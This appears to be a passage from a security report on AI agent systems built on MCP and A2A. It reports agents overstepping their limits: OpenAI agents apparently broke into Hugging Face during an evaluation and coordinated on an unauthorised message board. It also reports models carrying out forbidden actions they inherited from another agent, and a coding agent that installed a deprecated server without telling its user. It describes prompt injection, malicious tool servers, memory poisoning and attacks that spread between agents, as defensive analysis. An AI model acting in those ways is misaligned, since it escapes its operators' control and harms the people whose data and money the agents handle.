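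Better models may not solve the problem. Zhang et al. (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested nine agents on 2,000 attacks involving 405 tools and found that stronger models were more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions and calling tools. *The Model Context Problem*, by aicentral, reports a similar result from an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, which covered 1,312 test cases and 20 agents. Attacks succeeded most often against o1-mini, at 72.8%. But GPT-5 was among the most resistant models in Cursor, so more capable models aren't always more vulnerable. A model's training in how to treat text from tools presumably matters too.

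### A server that needs no help from the model

In September 2025, a malicious MCP server for email stole mail without influencing any model. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, has an official MCP server on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone copied its code, added a line, and published the result under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi Security in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, from version 1.0.16 onwards the package sent its developer a blind copy of every email.

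Koi put the downloads at about 1,500 a week and estimated that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. The email estimate depends on guesses about how many downloads led to active use. When Koi contacted the developer, he removed the package from npm, but that did not protect anyone who had already installed it. Koi advised users to uninstall version 1.0.16 and replace any credentials that the emails might have exposed.

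The agent in this case chose the right tool and entered the right recipient, but the server then added another recipient. The tool's description and results could both have been entirely accurate. Neither a more resistant model nor a filter for hostile text would have made a difference.

A network rule might not have helped either, because an email server has to contact the mail provider and a blind copy leaves through that same connection. The shop would have a better chance of catching the blind copy by comparing the recipients in the agent's requests with those in the mail provider's records.

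Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It gave the attacker only the emails that passed through it, less than an attacker can get by steering the agent. But it was more dependable than steering, much as the malicious code in the tests by Huang and colleagues succeeded every time. Malicious packages can also steal the credentials of the process they run in, which can give the attacker access to more than the data passing through the package.

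### Review, pinning and renewed approval

A team can check a tool server before connecting it, pin its description or version, ask for approval again when something changes, and keep servers with different levels of trust in separate contexts. Each of these measures covers different attacks.

| Check | Hostile description | Hostile result | Hostile code, as in the Postmark case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
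| Review before admission | Finds it if someone reads the full text | Misses it unless a trial run triggers it | Finds it if the reviewed version contains it |
| Pinning the description | Blocks later changes | No effect | No effect |
| Pinning the package version | Blocks changes that come with a new version | No effect on text from outside the package | Blocks later versions, if the team runs the server itself |
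| Renewed approval after a change | Works if the approver notices it | No effect | Works if the approver reads the new code |
| Separate contexts | Confines it to the tools in its own context | Confines it, except for what the team lets through | No effect on data the server already handles |

A marketplace listing is not a substitute for reviewing a tool server. The security company OX Security submitted a harmless test server as a stand-in for a malicious one, and 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted it, according to Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026).

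Automatic scanners reduce the work of a review, but they produce many false alarms. Huang and colleagues ran three existing scanners on 1,672 servers from marketplaces. One raised 577 alerts and another 165, and both flagged the same two malicious servers. The third raised 212 alerts and found neither. The researchers' own detector, Connor, runs each server in a simulated host and compares its behaviour with its stated purpose. It raised nine alerts and found both malicious servers. Connor can miss malicious behaviour that its trial requests don't trigger, and the researchers tested only servers that run without special configuration, so two in 1,672 is not a reliable estimate of how common malicious servers are.

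Teams can also have a language model review the servers. Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, built a test environment called SafeMCP and put hostile text into servers' descriptions and responses. They then asked three models whether each server was malicious. All three caught every attack written in plain words, but some attacks that the researchers had disguised by rewriting got past them.

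Fang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each server's responses to keep only the useful information. This generally reduced the attacks' success but did not stop them all. The attacks in SafeMCP were meant mainly to get agents to produce harmful text, rather than to take over another server's tools, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily a filter misses disguised text than of the risk to the shop.

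Some servers never go through a review because an agent installs them. The security company Glow Labs examined sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested an abandoned tool server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently supplied the server's name from its training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Requiring developers to request approval won't prevent this unless agents are also blocked from installing servers.

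Pinning means recording an approved version and refusing anything else. The host can pin a tool description by storing its hash, a short code computed from the text, and comparing it with the hash of each description the server sends. The team pins a package by specifying an exact version instead of "latest". Noma Security found that servers set to "latest" can fetch new code every time the agent loads them. A shop that had pinned a version of the Postmark package earlier than 1.0.16 would not have received the added line.

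The shop can't do this with the web reader, because the vendor runs it. The shop can pin the description, but the vendor can change the code behind it at any time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports OX Security data, collected between July and October 2026, in which 67% of MCP servers also ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls, where a customer can't verify which code is running.

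Pinning a tool's description doesn't constrain the results the tool returns. The ticket server's description could stay the same for years while every ticket it returns is new. Pinning also assumes that the approved version was safe, but 82% of the malicious servers in OX Security's data were malicious in the first version the company observed, so they had no known clean version to return to.

A pinned version also keeps its flaws. The most serious flaw Glow Labs found was in a browser-control server that its maintainers had archived. The flaw lets a prompt injection run any command on the machine, and the maintainers do not plan to fix it. A team that pins its servers needs someone to watch for security updates and replace servers that no longer get them.

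When a pinned description or version changes, someone has to approve the new one. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MCP clients have no built-in way to detect a changed tool definition after approval, and that the specification doesn't require a log of tool calls, so the team has to add both the detection and the log. Trail of Bits recommends an alert whenever a server adds a tool or changes a description.

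The approver needs to see the exact text that the model will read, with the changes marked. In another of Invariant Labs' experiments, Cursor asked the user to approve a call but hid most of an argument that contained a private key. Even with the full text on screen, people who approve many changes a day may stop reading them. Holding harmless changes for review in batches can help keep alerts rare enough to get attention.

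### Separate contexts and the weakest link

The ICML study concludes that the security of the least secure server connected to an agent limits the confidentiality of everything the agent can access, which it calls the weakest-link property. In the shop, customers' tickets would be only as safe as the outside vendor's web reader.

This seems right as a description of the worst case in a shared context, but a compromised server may still fail to get the data. The malicious servers in the study by Huang and colleagues never got Claude Desktop to misuse its built-in tools through text alone, and a host can block certain calls regardless of the model's output.

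Suppose ten tool servers share a context, with these invented probabilities of compromise in a year: 0.1% for each of nine well-vetted servers and 5% for the tenth. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one server is compromised is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 5.9%. If the tenth server has its own context, the chance that at least one of the other nine is compromised is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%. Most of the risk to the data behind those nine servers therefore came from sharing a context with the tenth.

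The shop could move the web reader to a separate research agent that has access to nothing else. The support agent would send the research agent a product name and get back an answer about recalls. The web reader's description would then never enter the context that contains customers' tickets, and the vendor would see only product names. The weakest-link property would apply within each context instead of across the whole system.

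That holds only as long as little passes between the two contexts. If the research agent returns a paragraph of free text, a hostile page can still get an instruction to the support agent. The instruction has to survive another model's summary, which may lower the odds of success but does not prevent the attack. On the map, the web reader's reach would rise from 5 to 6, because the research agent is one more component it can affect.

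The shop could limit the answer to a fixed form, such as "recalled" or "not recalled", plus a date. An attacker could then lie about the recall but could not send the support agent a command. The shop would also have to stop the support agent from putting customer details into its questions, and give the two agents separate memory stores.

The ICML abstract attributes the thefts to MCP's shared context but reports no comparison with separate contexts, and Huang and colleagues did not test separate contexts either. The case for separation therefore depends mostly on reasoning about what each model can read. The shop could test it by connecting the same hostile test server first to the support agent and then only to the research agent, and comparing how often customer data reaches the server.

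## Malicious instructions between agents and in shared memory

If the support agent accepts a hostile instruction from a web page and sends the billing agent a refund task, the billing agent sees an ordinary task from its usual sender. The task may no longer contain the attacker's wording or any sign of the web page.

### How an agent passes an instruction on

An agent that has accepted a hostile instruction can pass it on through its ordinary work, in the tasks it delegates, the summary it writes at the end of a conversation and the notes it saves to memory. It may repeat the attacker's exact words or rephrase them. For example, a support agent might write "Recall confirmed, refund order 512" in its own phrasing. This has the same effect as the attacker's wording, but a filter that looks for hostile language won't flag it.

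The billing agent is more likely to act on this message than on the same words in a web page. It has standing instructions from the shop to carry out the support agent's tasks, and the message arrives with a valid token in the place where the model normally receives its tasks. The message may also contain true details that the support agent looked up, such as the customer's order number. None of this shows that the customer or the shop wanted the refund. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that systems with several agents often assume, without checking, that the other agents are cooperative.

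Handing work over can also change how much authority a text has. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) cites research showing that a summary can keep the subject of a safety rule but lose its force, and that rebuilding an agent's context can give low-privilege text more authority. In a shop, one summary could both weaken the rule "never refund without a receipt" and present a stranger's claim as an established fact.

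### Relaying, replication and persistence

Relaying means that an affected agent forwards the instruction to another component. In the false refund, for example, the support agent forwards the instruction to the billing agent. The instruction stops there because the payments service contains no model to pass it on.

If each agent that receives a malicious instruction forwards it, the number of affected agents can grow each round. To spread this way, the text must get each agent to copy it as well as carry out the harmful action. If a paraphrase drops the instruction to copy, the spread stops.

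A malicious entry persists in shared memory, so it can affect an agent even after the operator has shut down the agent that wrote it. It can also replicate by leading each agent that reads it to save a similar entry. Deleting the original then leaves the copies in place, so recovery has to cover the memory store as well as the agents.

Two 2024 papers showed that an attack can replicate across agents. In *Prompt Infection*, hostile text copied itself between agents that exchanged messages. In *Agent Smith*, an image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents, which could read pictures as well as text, interacted in pairs. If every agent meets one other per round, the number affected can at most double each round, from one to 1,024 after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. The shop's agents don't mix this way, because its support agent always sends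 refunds to the same billing agent. *Agent Smith* is therefore better evidence that an attack can copy itself than of how fast it would spread in a business system.

Later work covered other kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues mention CORBA, an attack that keeps agents sending each other useless messages until they can no longer work together. They also mention two attacks on memory: AgentPoison, which plants hostile entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base, and MemoryGraft, which exploits agents' reuse of records of past work.

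Agents can also spread a harmful plan that no outsider supplied. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. An independent investigation, which Wu and colleagues summarise, found about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board that held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. This is evidence of large-scale coordination, but it does not show how many agents joined because of something they read on the board. Some may have reached the same plan independently or from the same task instructions, and nobody has established how they all found the board.

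### The shape of the network

Splitting work between agents can stop an attack that would succeed against a single agent. Liang and colleagues tried two existing attacks on single agents using GPT-4o, Qwen-VL-Max and Doubao-vision-pro, and the attacks succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts. The same attacks never led to a harmful action, such as deleting a file, when used against three multi-agent frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. In LangManus, a malicious pop-up affected the agent that browses the web, but its instruction did not reach the agent that manages files.

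That comparison probably makes the multi-agent systems look too secure relative to the single agents. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent merely clicked on a pop-up or gave a wrong answer, whereas an attack on a multi-agent framework had to cause a harmful action. The result also covers only attacks that took no account of how the agents were connected.

Liang and colleagues then built an attack that succeeded in 40% to 78% of cases across the three frameworks and five network shapes. It succeeded in 85% of cases across 20 scenarios against two existing applications, GPT-Researcher and TradingAgents. The attacker could place content where an exposed agent would read it and use the system's public interface, but could not read or alter messages between agents. The researchers describe a path in LangManus from the browsing agent through a supervisor and a planner to the file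 manager, which then deletes the target file. Every agent on that path passed on what looked like a legitimate subtask.

Keeping the network's layout secret gave little protection, because the agents' answers revealed enough about their roles and connections for the researchers to reconstruct it.

To predict where an attack will spread, Liang and colleagues give each agent a contamination value between 0 and 1. The influence on an agent in each round is the average contamination of the agents it receives input from, raised to a power above 1 (1.4 in their illustration) so that weak contamination fades. If an agent's only source is fully contaminated, the influence on it is 1. Adding three clean sources lowers the influence to 0.25^1.4, or about 0.14.

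This is a reasonable model of an agent that compares several answers before it acts. It fits the billing agent poorly, because that agent pays after a single refund task, no matter how many harmless messages it also receives.

How agents are connected still affects how an attack spreads when the agents don't compare sources. The next table assumes five agents and one attempt per link, with an invented probability of 0.3 that the attack crosses any given link. Liang and colleagues give MetaGPT as an example of a chain, where each agent hands work to the next, and CAMEL as one of a star, where all work goes through a central agent.

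| Shape | Where the attack starts | Other agents affected, on average | Chance of reaching one chosen agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | First agent | 0.43 | 0.8% (the last agent) |
| Star | An outer agent | 0.57 | 9% (another outer agent) |
| Star | The central agent | 1.2 | 30% (an outer agent) |
| Every agent linked to every other | Any agent | 2.1 | 53% (any other agent) |

The privileged agent at the end of the chain is about 65 times safer than it would be in the fully linked group. In the star, an attack on the central agent affects twice as many others as an attack on an outer one. Operators can't choose a shape for security alone, because the agents also use the links for legitimate work. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, another study that Wu and colleagues cite, found that defences against spreading instructions can make agents worse at working together.

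Liang and colleagues also propose a defence that adjusts how much agents trust each other according to their place in the network. A prototype blocked 94.8% of these attacks. The researchers call the experiments preliminary. They tested the defence against their own attack, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

### When an agent inherits harmful work

Wu and colleagues tested how a model responds when it takes over another model's work. They wrote 20 scenarios, in areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds, each with an action that the rules forbid. They gave a harmful request to a version of Qwen-27B with weakened safeguards. It inspected the task and issued a call to perform the forbidden action, and the researchers stopped the work before the call ran. They then gave this history to another model as if it were that model's own earlier work, with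 the single message "Continue".

For comparison, each model also received a legitimate task and, separately, the same harmful request stated directly. Harm counted only if a protected log recorded the model itself carrying out the forbidden action. Each percentage is based on 20 scenarios, each run once.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
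| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refused a direct request did not reliably refuse when it inherited the work. GLM-5.3 carried out the direct request in 4 of 20 scenarios and the inherited one in 11. The increase for Qwen means little because it already obeyed nearly every direct request. A model that an outside provider offered as GPT-5.5 did harm in 4 of 19 valid runs on direct requests and in 10 of 19 on inherited work, though it received the pending call as plain text instead of a structured call.

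The researchers also shortened the histories. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 shortened runs where a complete tool call remained, and in none of the 38 that broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. DeepSeek did no harm in any of its 60 shortened runs, but this is not a sign of resistance, because it also never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

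Wu and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might go along with inherited work:

- It may treat the previous agent's plan as already approved.
- It may tend to finish the obvious next step without returning to the question of permission.
- Accurate observations in the history may make the harmful conclusion seem better supported.
- A complete tool call may carry more weight than a description of the same action.

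The results of the shortened runs fit the last two explanations, but the experiment did not distinguish among the four. If the last explanation is right, a finished refund order in a handoff could be more dangerous than a paragraph arguing for a refund, unless a fixed program checks the order before execution.

The test is more like an agent resuming a half-finished job than an agent reading another agent's message. In the shop, the billing agent would see the support agent's task as a new message rather than its own earlier work, and might examine it more carefully. The low rates of harm on legitimate tasks may also understate the risk, because no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

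The researchers separately checked how public evaluation systems keep parallel runs apart. Two runs of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, had separate containers on a shared default network, and one could read a file that the other made available. Disabling the network for the receiving container stopped this. Harbor, another system, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. No model took part in these checks, so they don't show that an agent would find the path, but a map of the system would still need to include the shared network as a connection between runs.

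### The growth threshold

Wu and colleagues combine contact and acceptance in a formula from epidemiology. The reproduction number, R₀ = d × q, is the average number of new cases an affected agent produces. Here d is the number of other agents it contacts before someone repairs or isolates it, and q is the probability that a contact succeeds, meaning that the receiver becomes able to pass the attack on.

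An outbreak grows if each affected agent produces more than 1 new case on average, and declines if it produces fewer. With 4 contacts per agent and a success probability of 0.3 per contact, the average is 1.2. One initial case then leads on average to 1.2 cases in the first round, 1.44 in the second, and about 6.2 in the tenth. If the probability is 0.2, each agent produces an average of 0.8 new cases, and the tenth round averages about 0.11. The whole outbreak then averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first.

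The number of contacts an affected agent makes depends on how long it stays affected. An agent that contacts two others an hour makes 4 contacts if it stays affected for two hours, but 2 if the operator finds it after one hour. At a success probability of 0.3, this lowers the reproduction number from 1.2 to 0.6. Detection can therefore end a spread even if no model becomes more resistant.

The longer a hostile note stays in shared memory, the more agent sessions read it and can spread the attack. Suppose one new session reads the note each day, and one in ten of those sessions passes the attack on. A note that stays in memory for 30 days would produce 3 new cases on average, while one deleted after a week would produce 0.7.

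The experiment measured whether a model carried out a forbidden action, not whether it passed the plan to another agent, so its harm rates are not transmission rates. With 4 contacts, harm rates of 40% and 95% would give 1.6 and 3.8 in this formula, but neither would be a valid reproduction number. Wu and colleagues warn against deriving the reproduction number from their benchmark, in which they did not observe a spread through several agents. An operator would have to measure contacts, onward transmission and repair times in the running system.

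### Where the threshold misleads

The reproduction number, R₀, is an average, so a spread that starts from a single agent can die out by chance even when R₀ is above 1. If each compromised agent contacts 4 others and has a 0.3 chance of compromising each one, R₀ is 1.2, but the first agent compromises none of its contacts 24% of the time. About 60% of such outbreaks eventually die out. An attacker who starts ten independent outbreaks is almost certain to have at least one that continues.

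The threshold is less sharp in small networks because an attack soon runs out of new agents to affect. In a group of five agents, each linked to the other four, the reproduction number crosses 1 as the success probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the average number of other agents affected rises only from 1.3 to 2.1. The shop has only two agents, so a threshold for unlimited growth is of little use there.

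When some agents spread an attack to more agents than others do, a simple average can hide its growth. Suppose a large system has ten worker agents for every coordinator. An affected coordinator affects 3 workers on average, and an affected worker affects 0.5 of a coordinator, usually not the one that affected it. The average over all agents is (3 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 11, or about 0.73, so one would expect the attack to die out. But one affected coordinator leads to 3 affected workers, and they lead to 1.5 affected coordinators, so the attack grows by half every two rounds. The more general version of the formula in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* accounts for this by counting each kind of agent separately.

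Like the earlier odds along a path, these figures depend on the assumption that each contact succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model.

Most importantly for a system like the shop, an attack can do serious harm without growing. If the support agent affects only the billing agent, and succeeds four times in ten, the reproduction number is 0.4, but the shop still pays four false refunds for every ten attempts. The important measure in such a system is the probability that an attack reaches the agent that can pay out money, which depends on the paths to that agent. The threshold becomes useful in large groups of similar agents, where the damage depends on how many are affected.

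### The cross-protocol cases of October 2026

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that five organisations repaired the same type of flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws. He says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

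The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a server sends a request to an address supplied by an agent without checking where the address leads. Anyone who can steer the agent can make the server contact an internal service that outsiders cannot reach. If the shop ran its own web reader on its internal network and the reader had this flaw, it could contact the payments service, which would add an arrow between the two. Because an outside vendor runs the web reader, the flaw would put the vendor's internal services at risk instead.

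According to Mohiuddin, one of two tools on JPMorgan's documentation server checked addresses against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received, a flaw he rates as medium severity. Weaviate limited some of its address settings to Google's own servers. A flaw at the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

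Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking the destination, so a request to a permitted address could end at an internal one. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with discovering the flaw. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses.

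Google scored the flaw at 8.0 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and recorded no known exploitation. The score includes a high impact on the toolbox itself but none on other systems, which is the impact that matters most for containment. Yet according to the flaw's description, an attacker could make the toolbox contact internal services. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, listed only Google's score at the end of July. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) gives a score of 6.1 on CVSS version 3 and attributes it to NVD, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

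Mohiuddin calls the wider pattern protocol pivoting. Writing as Syed (2026), he described it in June in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a working document for the internet standards body IETF. The pattern has four steps. First, a hostile instruction enters the content that an agent reads. Second, the agent calls an MCP tool against an internal service. Third, the agent delegates a task to a second agent over A2A, and the second agent inherits the trust placed in the first. Fourth, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Each protocol's own checks could pass throughout, because the tool call and the task would both be well-formed.

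Google's record describes one server, an address that an attacker or a malicious prompt supplies, and a redirect. It involves no second agent or second agent protocol, so it does not support the iXBT article's description of the disclosed cases as attacks in which instructions passed from one agent to another. The June document sets out the four steps as a pattern for further study and gives no case in which they happened. Google's record is good evidence that an agent's tool server could be led to internal services, but not that an instruction moved from MCP to A2A.

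### Whether protocol pivoting is a new kind of attack

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. The attack does begin with a prompt injection, and its later steps depend on agents acting on what they read. A model that reliably ignored instructions in untrusted text would stop the attack at the first step.

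His description fits the disclosed flaws less well. Request forgery is an older fault in ordinary software, and Google's record leaves open the possibility that an attacker could supply the address without relying on a model's mistake. Google could repair the toolbox with address checks, even if no model became better at resisting prompt injection. Syed recommends checking the address at the moment of connection, because an address can pass an earlier check and then lead somewhere else. Syed also recommends repeating the check after every redirect.

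On the published evidence, protocol pivoting is a route through a system rather than a new kind of flaw. The name is useful because it draws attention to the handoff, where the second agent acts on the first agent's authority without checking who wanted the action. The same thing can happen just as easily between two agents that use the same protocol, or between two sessions that share a memory store.

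The shop could test whether the change of protocol makes the attack more likely to succeed. It would give the support agent the same hostile page many times. The support agent would send the refund task to the billing agent over A2A in half the runs and through an MCP tool in the other half, with the same wording and permissions. If the billing agent paid the false refund equally often in both halves, the change of protocol would have made no difference.

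## Credentials that spread a compromise and how to restrict them

The false refund goes through because the billing agent holds a token that the payments service accepts. Hostile text can lead the agent to misuse this token. An attacker who copies the token can keep using it even after the shop has repaired the agent.

Token theft and token misuse need different remedies. Replacing the token stops a thief from using the stolen copy, but it doesn't stop misuse, because the billing agent receives the new token and uses it the same way. A model that is better at ignoring hostile text makes misuse less likely but doesn't hinder a thief, who doesn't need the model. Restricting what the token permits helps against both.

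### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from the computer-sharing company Tymshare. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

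Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's directory would stop users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing to SYSX would stop users who had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. Protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

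He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the permission on its own directory, and being unable to keep them apart. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which authority to use before opening a file. But some programs needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The compiler's permission over SYSX is an example of ambient authority, which a program has because of its identity and which applies to whatever it requests, no matter who prompted the request. *Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, teaches the term with a version of Hardy's compiler.

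The billing agent's token lets it refund any order, just as the compiler could write to any file in SYSX. The order number in a refund task, like the file name, comes from someone with less authority than the agent. The payments service checks that the token allows the billing agent to issue refunds, then pays the refund.

The agent is harder to repair than the compiler in one respect. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could at least mark which authority each should use. A language model has no line of code that corresponds to "this refund is for the customer", so any reliable record of whose request a refund fulfills has to come from a program outside the model.

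Confused deputies also occur in agent systems when no model makes a mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one in a proxy, a tool server that connects many client applications to an outside service under a single identity. A user approves the proxy once, and the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser recording the approval. An attacker then registers their own application with the proxy and gets the user to click a link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker's application receives access in the user's name. To prevent this, the proxy should request the user's consent for each application before contacting the outside service, because only the proxy can tell the applications apart.

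### The Salesloft Drift breach

Many businesses had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Drift therefore held tokens for those accounts. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves used such tokens to export large volumes of data from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025), though the number that lost data may be smaller.

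The thieves then searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe this was the main purpose of the theft. Support tickets can contain passwords because people paste them in when they ask for help. On a map of components, each stolen credential adds an arrow from the customer's records to a system that may have had no connection to Drift.

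On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Those tokens could no longer be used to access Salesforce, but an Amazon key copied from a ticket would still have worked until its owner replaced it.

The first estimate of the breach's extent was also too small. On 26 August Google passed on Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A list of the tokens Drift held would have been a safer guide to the breach's extent than the tokens the thieves were known to have used.

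The email tokens did less damage than the Salesforce tokens because each one opened only an account that someone had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. The Salesforce tokens let the thieves query whole categories of records, such as users, sales opportunities and support cases. A chat agent may need some of those records, but it probably doesn't need to retrieve them in bulk.

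Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough because, according to The Hacker News, the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Binding the tokens to a key would have helped if the thieves could not copy or use the key. Google's report describes no manipulation of Drift's language model, so better resistance to prompt injection would probably not have helped.

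### A refund with a forwarded token

In the shop example, the billing agent's token doesn't show the payments service which customer a refund is for. One tempting fix is to send the customer's own token with the request.

Suppose the customer with the leaking kettle signs in. The shop's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives her one that lasts eight hours. All the shop's services accept it for anything she is allowed to do, such as reading her tickets, changing her address or requesting refunds on her orders. The support agent forwards the token to the billing agent, which forwards it to the payments service. The payments service can now refuse to refund somebody else's order.

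But every component along the way has held a copy of the full token. If the support agent's host attaches it to every call, the outside vendor that runs the web reader has a copy too. Anyone who steals the token from any of them can act as the customer at every service for the rest of the eight hours. The payments service would log the request under her name, whichever component or thief sent it.

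The current MCP specification forbids servers to forward tokens in this way. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July revision, a server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to another service. To call that service, it must use a separate token from the service's own authorization server. The client must name the intended server when it requests a token, but the token is bound to that server only if the authorization server supports such binding. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, the draft for the next revision, has the same prohibition.

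The rule applies directly to the shop's three tool servers. The shop has to adopt it itself for the A2A link between the two agents and for the payments service, which is an ordinary service. The reasons in the MCP guidance apply equally there. For example, a service may limit how many requests each caller can make, but a forwarded token hides who the caller is. The receiving service may also assume that the sender has already checked the token.

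Developers have found the ban hard to comply with. In *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, the software developer peteski22 (2025) objected that the June 2025 version forbade forwarding but gave servers no standard way to authenticate themselves to the services behind them. He argued that even official implementations couldn't comply.

### The same refund with exchanged tokens

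Token exchange is one way to fill that gap. Under the standard (RFC 8693) that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define, a component can trade the token it received for a narrower one that suits its next call. In the shop, the refund would go like this:

1. The customer clicks "refund" beside her $40 kettle, order 512. The website, which contains no language model, obtains token A and sends it to the support agent. Token A allows a refund of up to $40 on order 512 and lasts for half an hour, long enough for the conversation.
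2. The support agent sends A to the authorization server, proves its own identity and requests a token for the billing agent. It receives token B, which only the billing agent accepts. B covers the same order and amount, and expires after five minutes.
3. The billing agent receives the task with B, checks that B is meant for it, and exchanges B for token C. C also lasts five minutes, and only the payments service accepts it.
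4. The payments service checks C, confirms that nobody has already refunded the order, and pays.

The order number and the limit come from the customer's click and the shop's order database, before either agent has read the recall page. Where and when these values are set matters more than the exchange itself. If the authorization server issued a token for any order and amount the support agent requested, a hostile page could get the agent to request one for a $900 order, and every later check would pass.

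The standard lets a component request several permissions at several services in one exchange, but the component then gets every requested permission at every requested service. An agent that wanted to read tickets and issue refunds would also get the right to read payment records, if the payments service recognises the "read" permission. Requesting access to only one service per exchange avoids this. An ordinary permission is also only a word, such as "refund", which doesn't specify an order or an amount. The shop has to add fields for these, and the payments service has to enforce them.

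Tokens B and C can also record who is acting for whom. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, where the token identifies only the customer to the receiving service, from delegation, where it also identifies the component acting for her. Under delegation, C would name the customer, the billing agent as the current actor and the support agent as an earlier one. Of these actors, the payments service may consider only the current one when deciding whether to allow the request. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If the shop wants to refuse refunds that came through a suspect support agent, the authorization server has to apply that rule when deciding whether to issue the token.

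This record would help an investigator, but it lists only components that exchanged tokens. The author of the recall page never held a token, so the record would look the same whether or not the page had any influence.

### Binding a token to its holder

Tokens B and C would still be bearer tokens, so anyone who stole them could use them. To prevent that, the shop can bind each token to a cryptographic key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) describes how to do this. The component creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the component sends a short proof signed with the private key, and the receiving service rejects the token if the proof doesn't match the public key.

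Each proof covers the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. It doesn't cover the body of the request, where an order number and amount would normally go. The proof therefore shows that the billing agent's key was used to sign for a call to the refund address, but not which order the call was for. That is another reason to put the order and the limit in the token.

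*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes an alternative to DPoP. Both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, and the token works only over a connection that uses the client certificate it is bound to. This suits back-end services that already have certificates. DPoP also works for applications in a browser or on a user's device, where such certificates are awkward to manage.

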